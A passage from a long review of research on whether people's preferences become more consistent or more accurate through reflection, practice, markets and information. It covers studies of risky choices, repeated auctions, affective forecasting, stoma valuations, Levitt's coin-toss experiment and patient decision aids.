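| Choosing differently at 50 after giving up the safe option at 35 | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Every type except the last became less common. Students may have judged the later gambles against the safe amount they had given up, and considered this a good reason to choose differently. Benjamin and colleagues tested one version of this idea, which predicted that giving up the safe amount would make people take more risks. But about as many students became more cautious as became less cautious, and the researchers don't know why.

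They also estimated the students' risk aversion, represented in their model by a number γ. Someone with a γ of about 1.6 would be indifferent between $150,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. The researchers estimated from the untutored choices that a typical student had a γ of about 0.67. Such a student would value the gamble at about $159,000 and choose it over the certain $150,000.

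The average level of risk aversion did not change reliably as students reconsidered, although they chose risky options slightly more often. In the model, this is because they made fewer errors; the estimated variance of the errors fell by about 70%. If someone prefers nearly all the risky options, random errors mostly lead to safe choices, so fewer errors mean more risky choices even if preferences stay the same. However, the model assumes that students have a stable attitude to risk that fits expected utility, so every departure from that counts as an error.

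### Pressure to look consistent

Nielsen and Rehbeck argue that reconsidered choices deserve more weight because people make them with more information, having seen how their earlier answers conflict with the rule. But participants have also seen that a researcher is interested in the conflict, and may feel that a sensible person would remove it.

As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% when the choices conflicted. This shows that they weren't changing answers just because they were asked to reconsider. But it does not rule out pressure to look consistent, which would also lead people to leave matching answers alone.

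Hardly any students said they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted, but people may not notice such pressure or want to admit it. Benjamin and colleagues also point out weaknesses in their own wording. The screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, which hints at an error. The researchers suggest using "and" instead, and asking some people whether they would like to return to their original choice.

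Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman avoided most of this pressure by letting people revise 25 risky choices without mentioning any conflict. The average score still rose from 0.676 to 0.761, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with expected utility, so some of the improvement in other experiments is probably real. But people who get no explanation may miss conflicts they would want to correct, so this smaller change probably understates how much explanation can help.

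### Consistent answers and better answers

Like Savage, the students could remove a conflict by changing either answer. Benjamin and colleagues expected the students to move toward the answers they had given when the question was simplest, but found no sign of this. A researcher therefore can't skip the procedure by asking only the simplest version of the question and assuming that people would settle on that answer.

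If people are discovering a stable preference, they should settle on similar answers when they go through the procedure again. There is some evidence for this among the students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, which were a few weeks apart. Their untutored choices matched across sessions 72.5% of the time, and their final choices 77.7%. But this improvement is small compared with the reduction in conflicts between their answers within each session.

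When students changed their answers, they said in 46% of cases that their original choice was a mistake, and in 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rule, since the students may have come to understand their preferences better. But the questions may have given some students a new preference, and their final choices would then be a poor guide to what they wanted before the experiment.

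Some students had no clear ranking to report even after seeing that their choices were inconsistent. When they declined to rank options they had preferred in a cycle (such as A over B, B over C, and C over A), the most common reason, given in 46% of cases, was that they did not know which one they preferred.

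## Experiments that repeat the valuation

More practice might have helped some of these students work out which option they preferred. The economist Charles Plott, who had tried and failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, argued for a similar idea in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but have to discover them through "reflection and practice".

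Plott described three stages in how people respond to an unfamiliar task. They start with impulsive answers, which may conflict with one another. With practice, feedback and a reason to care about the result, they settle on stable answers that fit theories of rational choice. Eventually they also take into account that other people are choosing rationally. If this is right, inconsistent first answers are beginners' errors, and researchers should rely on the later ones.

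Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology to explain mistakes but treated rational behavior as needing no explanation (recounted in Sugden, 2024, *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*). He compared this to studying only optical illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. By the same reasoning, we should ask why people's answers become consistent with practice. One possible explanation is that they have discovered what they want, but there are others.

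### Two reasons why answers settle

In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed the shaping hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people who have only a vague idea of what something is worth to them may move their valuation toward a market price they see, even if the price contains no information that should matter to them.

An invented example shows how similar the two processes can look. Two groups of three people say how much they would need to be paid to drink something nasty. The middle request becomes the price, and in the next round everyone moves their request halfway toward that price.

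| Round | Requests in group A | Requests in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.40, £0.80, £1.60 | £0.60, £1.40, £2.00 |
| 2 | £0.60, £0.80, £1.20 | £1.00, £1.40, £1.70 |
| 3 | £0.70, £0.80, £1.00 | £1.20, £1.40, £1.55 |

After a few more rounds, hardly anyone's answer changes. A researcher who watched only group A couldn't tell from these stable answers whether its members had discovered how much they dislike the drink or the prices had shaped their answers. The person who started at £0.40 would have ended up near £1.40 if they had taken the place of the person who started at £0.60 in group B. Researchers therefore need to compare groups that saw different prices. If they assign people to groups at random, discovery should leave the groups with similar averages, while shaping can bring answers closer together within each group and move the groups' averages apart.

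*Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) ran this test with 200 students in 32 groups of five or seven. The drink was equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink, so the students had no shop price to copy and could not resell it. After tasting 30 ml, they said which prices on a list from 1p to £3 they would accept to drink another 60 ml. The group's middle valuation set the price. Anyone who had asked for less drank the mixture immediately and received that price at the end of the session. Each group did this six times.

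In the first round, differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation in people's requests, about what random assignment alone would produce. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. This result is hard to explain without shaping, because randomly formed groups should have had much the same preferences to discover.

Tufano also estimated that people closed about 77% of the gap between their own last request and the last price in each round. That figure is probably too high, because requests that vary randomly around a fixed value will usually fall after an unusually high one and rise after an unusually low one, which looks like movement toward the price. The comparison between groups does not have this problem. But some students may have treated the price as a hint about how bad 60 ml would be, since they had tasted only half that amount. Those who kept asking for too much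 never found out how bad it was.

Other researchers have found shaping less consistently. Tufano notes that Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) found no significant sign of it in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, although the paper's full title adds that experience creates new anomalies. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found that uninformative prices influenced people's valuations. The effects lasted to varying degrees as people gained experience, which may have strengthened them in some circumstances.

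### Which mistakes a market corrects

Defenders of Plott's hypothesis need to explain how people would learn what they want from trading in a market. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) suggests that people correct the mistakes that cost them something. Suppose someone bids £8 for an item that is worth £5 to them. If the price is £6, they buy it at a loss and have a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £4, they get a bargain, and if it is £9, they don't buy the item. In both cases they have no reason to change their bid. So a repeated market may correct the bids of people whose true values are close to the price but leave many other bids wrong.

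The best evidence for this kind of learning comes from a well-known gap between buying and selling prices. People typically ask for much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the gap shrinks when they take part in repeated auctions. They may be discovering their preferences, but the auction design could also explain the change. In many of the experiments, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, which is higher than most people's bids. When people were selling, the equivalent price was lower than most of their asking prices. If people simply move their bids and asking prices toward the auction price, the gap will shrink even if they learn nothing about their preferences.

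In a 2001 experiment described by Loomes and colleagues, Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler held repeated auctions of coffee mugs in groups of ten. Under the usual rule, buyers' offers rose and sellers' requests fell. When the buying price was instead set low, at the ninth-highest bid, and the selling price correspondingly high, buyers' offers fell and sellers' requests rose. Since the mugs were the same, at least part of the change must have come from the auction rule.

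Loomes and colleagues then designed an experiment to control for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, so some of the improvement seems real. But preference reversals did not become less common, so a person could become more consistent in one respect and not in another.

Harsher feedback can remove reversals. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people trade in circles and lose money whenever their prices contradicted their choices. The participants soon stopped reversing, even with new bets. In later work by Todd Cherry and colleagues, people who learned this lesson also reversed less on hypothetical gambles for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Jason Shogren got similar results just by explaining how people could lose money this way. People mostly responded by lowering their price for the long shot, which makes them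 harder to exploit but does not show that their original price was wrong.

### Experienced traders

People who trade for a living have had far more practice than anyone gets in a laboratory. In 2003, the economist John List studied traders at a sports card market. He gave each person one of two similar souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people know which souvenir they prefer, about half should want to swap. Experienced traders swapped about that often, but inexperienced ones usually kept the one they were given. Loomes and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices was also smallest among the most experienced traders.

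Experience may not have caused this difference, since people who are reluctant to part with things are less likely to become dealers. List therefore later encouraged randomly chosen collectors to trade more, and reported in 2011 that they became more willing to swap. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard had tested in 2010 whether people avoid swapping because trading itself makes them uneasy. They made some participants trade during practice rounds and let others decline. Those who had been made to trade swapped freely afterwards, while the others remained reluctant. This suggests that many people are held back by unease about trading, and that practice can remove it without teaching them which souvenir they like better.

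Professional experience also leaves some errors in place. List found in 2002 that even sports card dealers could value a larger set of cards less than a smaller one, much like the people who offered less for dinnerware when it came with some broken pieces. People are not entirely consistent even when buying food. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares choices in a laboratory with supermarket purchases and finds signs that the setting influences what shoppers buy. Participants in a laboratory have to learn unfamiliar rules, whereas shoppers know the task but may want different things at different times of the day or year. Buying soup in winter and salad in summer, for example, doesn't mean that someone has failed to discover their preferences.

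### Paying for animal welfare

Governments often want to know what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. In contingent valuation, interviewers describe a change and ask people whether they would pay for it. In 1993, a panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that interviewers name a single price and ask for a yes or no. This is a sensible way to question people who already know what the change is worth to them.

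Many researchers ask about a second price to learn more about each person. If someone agrees to pay £10, the interviewer might ask about £20, and if they refuse, about £5. But people's answers often depend on the starting price. Suppose a change is worth £12 to someone, but they give the starting price a weight of 0.3 and their own value a weight of 0.7. If the interviewer starts at £10, they answer as if the change were worth £11.40, accepting £10 and refusing £20. If the interviewer starts at £30, they answer as if it were worth £17.40, refusing £30 but accepting £15. The researcher would then put the value between £15 and £30, which is too high.

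In *Learning design contingent valuation (LDCV)*, Bateman, Burgess and colleagues (2008) asked people these two-price questions about a series of improvements in the welfare of farm animals, so that they could become familiar with the task before the last valuation. The researchers compared three accounts of what people would do. If people had fully formed preferences, their first answers should have been as good as their last. If they had only arbitrary values of the kind Ariely and colleagues described, their answers might have agreed with each other but should have kept depending on the prices that came first. If they were discovering their preferences, the influence of those prices should have faded.

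Bateman and colleagues found that as people repeated the exercise, their answers moved toward what standard economic theory predicts, and the usual bias and anchoring disappeared. The researchers therefore rejected both the view that people's preferences are fully formed and the view that they are arbitrary.

This result supports Plott's hypothesis, because we would expect shaping to produce anchoring. But people may have learned how to answer two-price questions rather than how much they care about farm animals. They did not visit a farm or find out how it felt to have paid. Shaping could also produce this result. If everyone sees many prices from much the same range over the series, their answers may all drift toward the middle of that range. The starting price would then have little influence on their final answers, but a different range might have led to different answers.

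Claudia Aravena and colleagues, in *Testing preference formation in learning design contingent valuation (LDCV) using advanced information*, developed a way to separate these possibilities in a survey about how much extra people in Chile would pay for renewable energy. They distinguish four types of preference:

| Type | Do the answers agree with one another? | Where does the value come from? |
|---|---|---|
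| Well formed | Yes, from the start | The person already has it |
| Discovered | Yes, after practice | Repetition and experience reveal it |
| Shaped | Yes | Earlier prices influence it |
| Inconsistent | No | It is arbitrary |

Aravena and colleagues call well-formed and discovered preferences rational and the other two types irrational, and argue that governments should base policy on the rational ones. They repeat the questions and also give respondents information in advance. This could help because respondents are more likely to see a second price as haggling or a hint when it surprises them.

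It is hard to tell, though, whether a particular person's preference was discovered or shaped by the prices they saw. Someone who refuses to pay $20 a month, hesitates at $10 and eventually settles on $8 could be either case. To know which, we would have to know where the same person would have settled after seeing other prices. Researchers can estimate how common shaping is by comparing randomly chosen groups who saw different prices, but they can't tell from this which people were affected.

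### Easy practice and hard practice

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied which kinds of practice make preferences more stable. They asked 84 students to evaluate unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and how many points they earned toward the students' pay. One group read descriptions of the noises, and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which the two noises were identical except that one earned fewer points. The last group made hard choices, such as whether to accept a louder noise for more points. Both choice groups then heard the noise they had picked.

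All four groups then chose between every pair of ten new noises, 45 choices in all, and said how sure they were. Finally, they rated the ten noises. Choices that conflicted with these ratings became less common over time. Among students who had started by hearing the noises without choosing, the share of conflicting choices fell from 35% to 21%.

Students who had practiced on easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who had practiced on hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely think the easy choices gave them a false sense of knowing what they wanted. In the same way, a patient who has only considered whether they would prefer a short hospital stay to a long one may feel ready to decide about a stoma, although they have not yet had to give up anything they value. Hoeffler and Ariely also conclude that hard choices led to more stable preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker because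 the total number of conflicts did not differ significantly between the groups in their planned comparisons.

In another experiment, 182 students read about products such as computers and bicycles, and half of them also chose between two products. Those who chose then gave slightly narrower ranges for how important each feature was, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. They were also judging how much the features mattered to the average student, not to themselves.

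The last experiment dealt with students' own preferences. Thirty-nine students made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. As they went on, they chose faster and gave narrower ranges for the importance of price, capacity and power. In 60% of the first six choices, they passed over an oven that they later rated higher than the one they chose, compared with 49% of the last six. This is an improvement, but choosing at random would give a rate of only about 67%. The later choices were also made closer to the ratings, so they would tend to match them better even if the students' preferences were just drifting.

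*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) has a similar problem. Participants chose between the same pairs of lotteries in five rounds, and their choices became more rational. When someone's first and last choices for a pair differed, researchers asked which lottery they preferred. For the seven pairs in which neither lottery was obviously better, between 66% and 80% named the one they had chosen last. The paper treats this as a sign that people were learning their preferences, but they could also have been repeating their most recent answer. The other two pairs are more informative because one lottery was clearly better. People rarely switched on these, and 14 of the 17 who did said they preferred the better lottery.

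Hoeffler and Ariely add that experience can change a preference as well as stabilize it. Most people dislike their first bitter beer, and some come to like bitterness after years of drinking sweeter beers. Their tastes have probably changed, so it would be misleading to say that they preferred bitter beer all along and needed practice to find out.

### Preferences that nobody gets around to learning

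In 2020, Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig ran an online experiment in which they assigned people preferences to check whether people discovered them. Participants chose among made-up goods that were worth different amounts to them. They started with only guesses about these amounts and learned more by trying the goods.

Participants learned most, but not all, of their assigned preferences. They tried fewer new goods as the experiment went on, and most of their reversals came in the early rounds. The goods whose value they failed to learn were often rare, looked unpromising at first, or appeared alongside something more attractive. Their choices could therefore become stable while some of their guesses were still wrong. The models of learning one's own utility predict this, because in them people sensibly stop exploring when another trial isn't worthwhile. A bad first impression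 can then last indefinitely, since someone who thinks they hate olives will rarely try them again and discover they were wrong.

More experience doesn't always help either. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who compares how much they enjoyed something with how much they expected to, and updates their beliefs about what they like. How much they learn depends on which goods they have tried together. For example, someone who always has coffee with cake may know that the combination is worth 10 to them, but the coffee could be worth 7 and the cake 3, or the other way round. Having the two together again would not settle this, but having coffee without cake might. The paper points out that shops and digital platforms partly control which combinations people encounter, and so how quickly they learn.

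### Decisions that allow no practice

A patient deciding about a permanent stoma has a stronger incentive to get the answer right than an experimental participant paid £2 to drink vinegar. But incentives help people learn only when people can discover their mistakes, and this patient will experience only one of the treatments. If they choose the stoma and are unhappy, they will not know whether they would have been unhappier with a shorter life. They also cannot use what they learn to make the decision again.

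The patient also has little chance to experience a stoma in varied circumstances. Even someone who has had a temporary stoma had it alongside cancer treatment and recovery from surgery, and may find it hard to separate their effects. People can get even less feedback on their answers to questions about public goods. A person who agrees to pay for protecting a remote wetland may never see it or notice the cost in their taxes.

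Such people can practice making trade-offs. A doctor could ask the patient about several hard, hypothetical choices instead of one, starting with a loss of 5% of life expectancy on one day and 40% on another. If the patient gives about the same answer both times, the starting number probably did not produce it. If the patient accepts a much larger loss when the questions start at 40%, the answer is still easy to change, which the doctor could not have learned from a single confident reply.

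## Predicted and actual satisfaction after real decisions

A doctor can use hypothetical questions to learn how firm a patient's answer is, but not how the patient will feel about the treatment two years later. Researchers study that by following people who have lived through an outcome and comparing how they feel with what they expected.

### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. Many studies have found that people overestimate how much events such as a breakup or a lost election will affect their happiness. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues named this error the impact bias. They think it happens partly because people concentrate on the event and forget what else will occupy them (focalism), and partly because people overlook how quickly they will get used to it (adaptation neglect). In an example from *Self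 vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, someone imagining a serious illness thinks of the fear and suffering but not of support from other people or a job they enjoy.

Wilson and colleagues tested for focalism with college football fans, who overestimated how much their team's win or loss would affect their happiness. They also overestimated how much they would think about the game, and this accounted for their error. When the researchers had them consider what else they would be doing that week, their predictions became more accurate but were still too extreme.

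An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a patient's mood is usually 70 out of 100 but would fall to 30 whenever they thought about their stoma. If they thought about it for a tenth of the day, their average mood would be 66. If they expected to think about it for half the day, they would predict an average of 50, even if they knew exactly how bad those moments would be.

More information about a stoma could make this worse if it keeps people focused on the bag. In *Impact of Disgust on Intentions to Undergo Colorectal Surgery*, an online experiment with 319 non-patients, those who received detailed information and pictures about stoma care were less willing to have surgery for colorectal cancer. The pictures may have corrected an overly optimistic idea of stomas, or they may have made people overlook the rest of life after surgery. We can't tell which from this experiment,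 because none of the participants went on to have the operation.

### What people think the question means

Part of the impact bias may come from how researchers measure it. They typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think of the event, so their predictions and later reports would be about different feelings.

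Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who supported either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness after an Obama victory would be about 3 on a scale from 1 to 9, whether they were asked about their happiness in general or about the result. After Obama won, those who rated their happiness in general were much happier than they had predicted, but those who rated their happiness about his election were as unhappy as they had expected.

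In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of the students who predicted their happiness "in general" after an election said they had taken the question to be about the result. Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent this misunderstanding in a study of exam grades, where most students did worse than they had expected. Among these students, those asked the usual question had predicted a happiness of 4.4 after a disappointing grade but later reported 6.4. Others first answered separate questions about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. They predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so their error was about two-thirds smaller.

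Wilson and Gilbert defended their position in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). Much of their reply disputes Levine and colleagues' review of 84 studies, which found large errors when people reported their general feelings after a delay and smaller errors when they reported their feelings about the event. Wilson and Gilbert argued that the review left out studies that contradicted it and misclassified others. They also offered other explanations for the experiments. For example, asking students whether a grade will affect their overall mood might reduce focalism by reminding them that the grade won't matter much, rather than clarify the question.

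Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* with further analyses that they think rule out focalism as the explanation, and with a new experiment. People who had read only a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.9 on a 9-point scale. Others who read the article averaged 4.3 immediately afterwards, which was not reliably different from the prediction. But the average was 3.4 among those who answered a few questions about the writing before rating their feelings, and 2.9 among those who watched a neutral two-minute video before doing so.

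Wilson and Gilbert had treated such short delays as unimportant, so this result supports Levine and colleagues' position. It also shows that people can correctly forecast the worst moment and still learn little from that forecast about the rest of the day. Levine and colleagues accept that focalism and adaptation neglect are real, and that people overestimate how much events affect their general happiness. The dispute is mostly about how large that error is, and the exam study suggests that the usual question makes it look considerably larger than it is.

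People predict their feelings more accurately for ordinary days. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings up to nine times during that day. They overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. Their predictions of negative feelings averaged 29.5, almost the same as their ratings when they looked back on the day that evening, but their ratings during the day averaged only 23.7. Their predictions were therefore too pessimistic compared with how they felt during the day, but not compared with how they remembered it.

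### Five years after a major event

The best large-sample evidence on major events avoids the wording problem because the survey never mentions the event. Every year, the German Socio-Economic Panel asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, and for many years it also asked how satisfied they expected to be in five years. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015) uses more than 180,000 annual responses from 1991 to 2004 to compare what people predicted soon after an event with what the same people reported five years later.

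People who had recently lost a husband or wife underestimated their later satisfaction by an average of 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had become unemployed or disabled were also too pessimistic, while the newly married were too optimistic.

Odermatt and Stutzer describe the role of adaptation with a simple model. If a person's circumstances stay the same,

predicted satisfaction = (1 − α) × later satisfaction + α × present satisfaction,

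where α is 0 for someone who foresees adaptation fully and 1 for someone who does not foresee it at all. Suppose a widow's satisfaction is 5 now and will be 7 in five years. If α is 0.3, she predicts 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4, which is 0.6 points too low.

She could make the same mistake for a different reason, such as wrongly assuming that she will never find another partner. To rule this out, Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at people who were still widowed after five years. These people hadn't found a new partner, so they can't have been too pessimistic about finding one, yet they underestimated their satisfaction by a similar amount. The results were also similar for people who stayed married or disabled, but not for people who stayed unemployed, perhaps because many had expected to find work and so made more hopeful predictions.

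The researchers also checked whether pessimistic people are more likely to lose their jobs. They looked at people who became unemployed because their workplace closed, since those job losses had little to do with personality. These people underestimated their recovery even more than other unemployed people did. A later version of the paper, Stutzer and Odermatt (2017), added separation and divorce. People also mispredicted their satisfaction after these events, but the researchers did not find the same signs of unforeseen adaptation.

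This is good evidence that people underestimate how far they will adapt, even when they are already living with the change. But it doesn't show how well people predict their satisfaction before they marry or become disabled, when they could use the prediction to make a decision. There is little sign that experience improves these predictions. People who had married or lost a job more than once made somewhat smaller errors, but the difference could be due to chance.

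Overlooking adaptation is riskiest when people trade one area of life against another, according to the University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019), a summary of the study. People tend to get used to material goods more easily than to social circumstances, so overlooking adaptation distorts their view of some options more than others. Someone who moves away from friends for a higher salary may soon stop noticing the money and still miss the friends.

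### Three groups rate the same stoma

Miles and colleagues, and Bossema and colleagues, found that patients who have a stoma would give up much less to be without one than other patients would. The public often rates an illness as worse than people who have it do. The obvious explanation is that patients know what the illness is like. If that is the whole explanation, people who used to have a stoma should rate life with one about as highly as people who have one now.

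In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues tested this by surveying 95 people with a colostomy, 100 former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. They used the time trade-off method, in which people say how many years in good health would be as good as a longer life with the condition. Someone who considers eight healthy years as good as ten years with a colostomy gives life with a colostomy a value of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did, even though they had lived with one themselves.

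So experience alone does not make people value life with a stoma highly. Former patients may have forgotten what it was like, as the paper's title suggests. They might remember the leaks and the embarrassment but not the uneventful days. Participants in Moeck and colleagues' study similarly remembered their days as worse than they had felt at the time.

Their values may also have changed back. A person with a stoma might come to care less about bodily privacy, then care about it again once the stoma is gone. In that case, the former patient may remember everything correctly and still be willing to give up more years to avoid another stoma, and both groups would be reporting their preferences accurately.

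The two groups may also use the answer scale differently. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them* that people who rate a health condition also have to decide what the numbers mean. Someone with a stoma might take 100 to mean the best life they can now expect, while a healthy person takes it to mean perfect health. The patient could then rate a life at 80 and the healthy person rate the same life at 60, even if they agree about what it is like. This plausibly explains gaps in ratings out of 100, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap between current and former colostomy patients, because a year of life means much the same to both groups.

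Lacey and colleagues also suggest that people may judge a condition by comparing it with their present state. A healthy person would then see a stoma as a loss, while someone who has one would see its removal as a gain. Loss aversion would lower the healthy person's valuation. It could also explain the low valuations of former patients, who would again see a stoma as a loss.

The two groups of patients may also have differed from the start. Those who disliked their colostomy most may have been keener to have it reversed. People who expected to have it for only a few months also had less time to get used to it and less reason to try. The survey data can't separate these explanations, because they come from different people at one time. Researchers would have to question the same patients before they get a colostomy, while they have it and after its reversal, and have them keep a diary in between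 to show whether they later misremember how they felt. If their memories matched the diary but they now valued life with a colostomy less, it would be more likely that their values or their point of comparison had changed.

Results for pain suggest that knowledge matters in some cases. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected healthy people to underestimate how bad conditions without clear outward signs are, and found that pain patients valued life with pain less than other people did. If patients always adapted, or always rated their own condition generously, we would expect the usual gap, in which patients give the higher ratings. Pain is harder to picture than a stoma, so healthy people may underestimate how bad pain is while overestimating how bad a stoma is.

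### Letting a coin decide

Comparing people who made different decisions doesn't show whether the decisions caused any difference in their happiness. People who quit their jobs, for example, may be happier than people who stayed because they had better jobs to go to. The economist Steven Levitt describes a way around this problem in *Heads or Tails* (2020). In 2013, he set up a website where people struggling with a decision could have a computer toss a coin for them. For most questions, heads meant making a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, and tails meant leaving things as they were.

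People tossed more than 22,000 coins. After two months, 63% of those who replied to a survey had followed the result of their toss, compared with the 50% we would expect if it had no influence. On important decisions, the figure was 56%. Heads made people about 11 percentage points more likely to make an important change, so the toss determined what roughly one person in nine did.

Because the coin was random, people who got heads and people who got tails should have been equally happy on average if it had no effect. Six months later, among those with important decisions, the heads group was happier by about 0.241 points on a 10-point scale. Levitt attributes this whole difference to the people who changed something because of the coin, so he divides it by the share of such people:

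0.241 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.15 points.

This is a very large effect, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.4. After two months, the effect on happiness was too small to distinguish from zero. Less important changes, taken together, had no clear effect at either time, although going on a diet seemed to make people happier after two months. The six-month estimate for quitting a job was 5.2 points out of 10, which is hard to believe and shows how unreliable the results for single questions are.

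The calculation also assumes the coin affected happiness only by making people change something. Suppose getting heads made everyone 0.1 points happier for some other reason, such as feeling encouraged to take control of their lives. Dividing by 0.112 would turn that into an apparent benefit of 0.9 points from making a change.

Levitt recruited mostly through media connected with his popular *Freakonomics* books, and participants tended to be young, male and highly educated. They had also chosen to use a coin toss to help with a life decision. Even among these people, the results apply only to those undecided enough to follow the toss, and not, for example, to someone who is sure about their marriage.

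Many participants did not answer the later surveys, and those who did reported their own happiness. To check their answers, Levitt had encouraged everyone to name a friend or relative who could also reply, and about 30% did. Friends agreed with participants about 90% of the time on whether they had made an important change, and also rated those who had made one as happier. Levitt found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply if they had got heads. But too few friends replied to check the 2.15-point estimate.

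Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If undecided people had weighed their options correctly, he argues, they should have ended up about equally happy either way. But he did not ask people how happy they expected to be after each choice, so we don't know whether they mispredicted their feelings. For example, they may have known they would be happier in another job and still dreaded telling their boss.

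### Happiness and other things people want

Levitt's argument also assumes that people were trying to be as happy as possible. Suppose someone correctly expects to be 2 points happier after leaving their partner, but keeping a promise matters as much to them as those 2 points, so they are undecided. If enough people like this toss a coin, those who leave will be 2 points happier on average than those who stay, which is about what Levitt found.

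Levitt has some evidence against this interpretation. Two months after the toss, people who had made an important change because of the coin were much more likely to think they had decided correctly. If they had gained happiness only by giving up something they valued equally, we would expect more of them to have doubts. However, people are good at finding reasons for whatever they have done, as the swapped-photograph experiments showed. Happiness and thinking one had decided correctly were also only weakly correlated (0.18), so a researcher can't use one to measure the other.

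The same distinction matters when people adapt to something they did not want. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their feelings in electronic diaries before and after the September 11 attacks. A few months after the attacks, their everyday feelings were no different from before, although they still felt intensely sad, anxious and angry when asked about the attacks. Anyone who had predicted months of constant misery would have misjudged their future feelings, but would still have been right to want the attacks not to happen.

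A mistaken forecast undermines a preference only to the extent that the preference depends on it. If a patient refuses a stoma because "I'd be miserable for the rest of my life," the doctor can explain what is known about how patients adapt, which gives the patient a reason to reconsider. If the patient says "I don't want my daughter to have to change the bag," evidence that most patients end up satisfied does not resolve that concern. It would be more useful to find out whether the patient could learn to change the bag alone.

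## Trials of information, structured reflection and group discussion

A doctor who tells a frightened patient how others have adapted to a stoma is applying the remedy thesis to one person. Researchers have tested the same idea in more organized forms, from leaflets that patients read alone to weekend-long debates among hundreds of voters. Nearly all of these trials can show that people's answers changed, but it is much harder to show that the new answers were better.

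### Decision aids

Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that set out a patient's options, describe their benefits and harms, and help the patient work out how much each matters. An aid for the stoma patient would give recurrence and survival figures for both treatments and explain what living with a stoma involves. It might also have the patient rate the importance of privacy, bowel control and a longer life.

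*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared decision aids with usual care for 71 decisions, such as whether to have cancer screening or a joint replacement. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. They also felt more sure of their values, and fewer left the decision to their clinician. The gains in knowledge and accuracy are clear improvements, because how often a treatment works has a right answer.

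The review also reports that people with an aid were 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, though the evidence for this is less certain. This measure can rise even if choices match values no better than before. Suppose 80% of patients choose in line with their stated values, with or without the aid, but the aid raises the share who know enough about their options from 40% to 70%. If knowing enough and choosing in line with one's values are unrelated, the share who do both rises from 32% to 56%, a 75% increase.

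Even a closer match between patients' stated values and their choices would not prove that they had chosen better, because patients who already lean toward one treatment may adjust their stated values to fit it. The students in Simon and colleagues' study did this when they decided that commuting mattered more than they had first thought.

Patients who used decision aids regretted their decisions about as much as those who didn't. Regret seems to be a better test, but this result is hard to interpret because patients never experience the treatment they turned down. An aid may also make people more aware of what they gave up, which could hide some of the benefit of choosing well.

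Some aids include exercises that ask people to state what matters to them, and trials of these exercises suggest what reflection adds to information. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of trials of 43 such methods, found that they reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by about 4 percentage points, compared with no exercise or a less explicit one. The most successful exercises used multicriteria decision analysis, in which people weigh several criteria and combine them into a score for each option. Part of this advantage may be automatic, because anyone who picks the option with the best score will appear to have chosen in line with their values.

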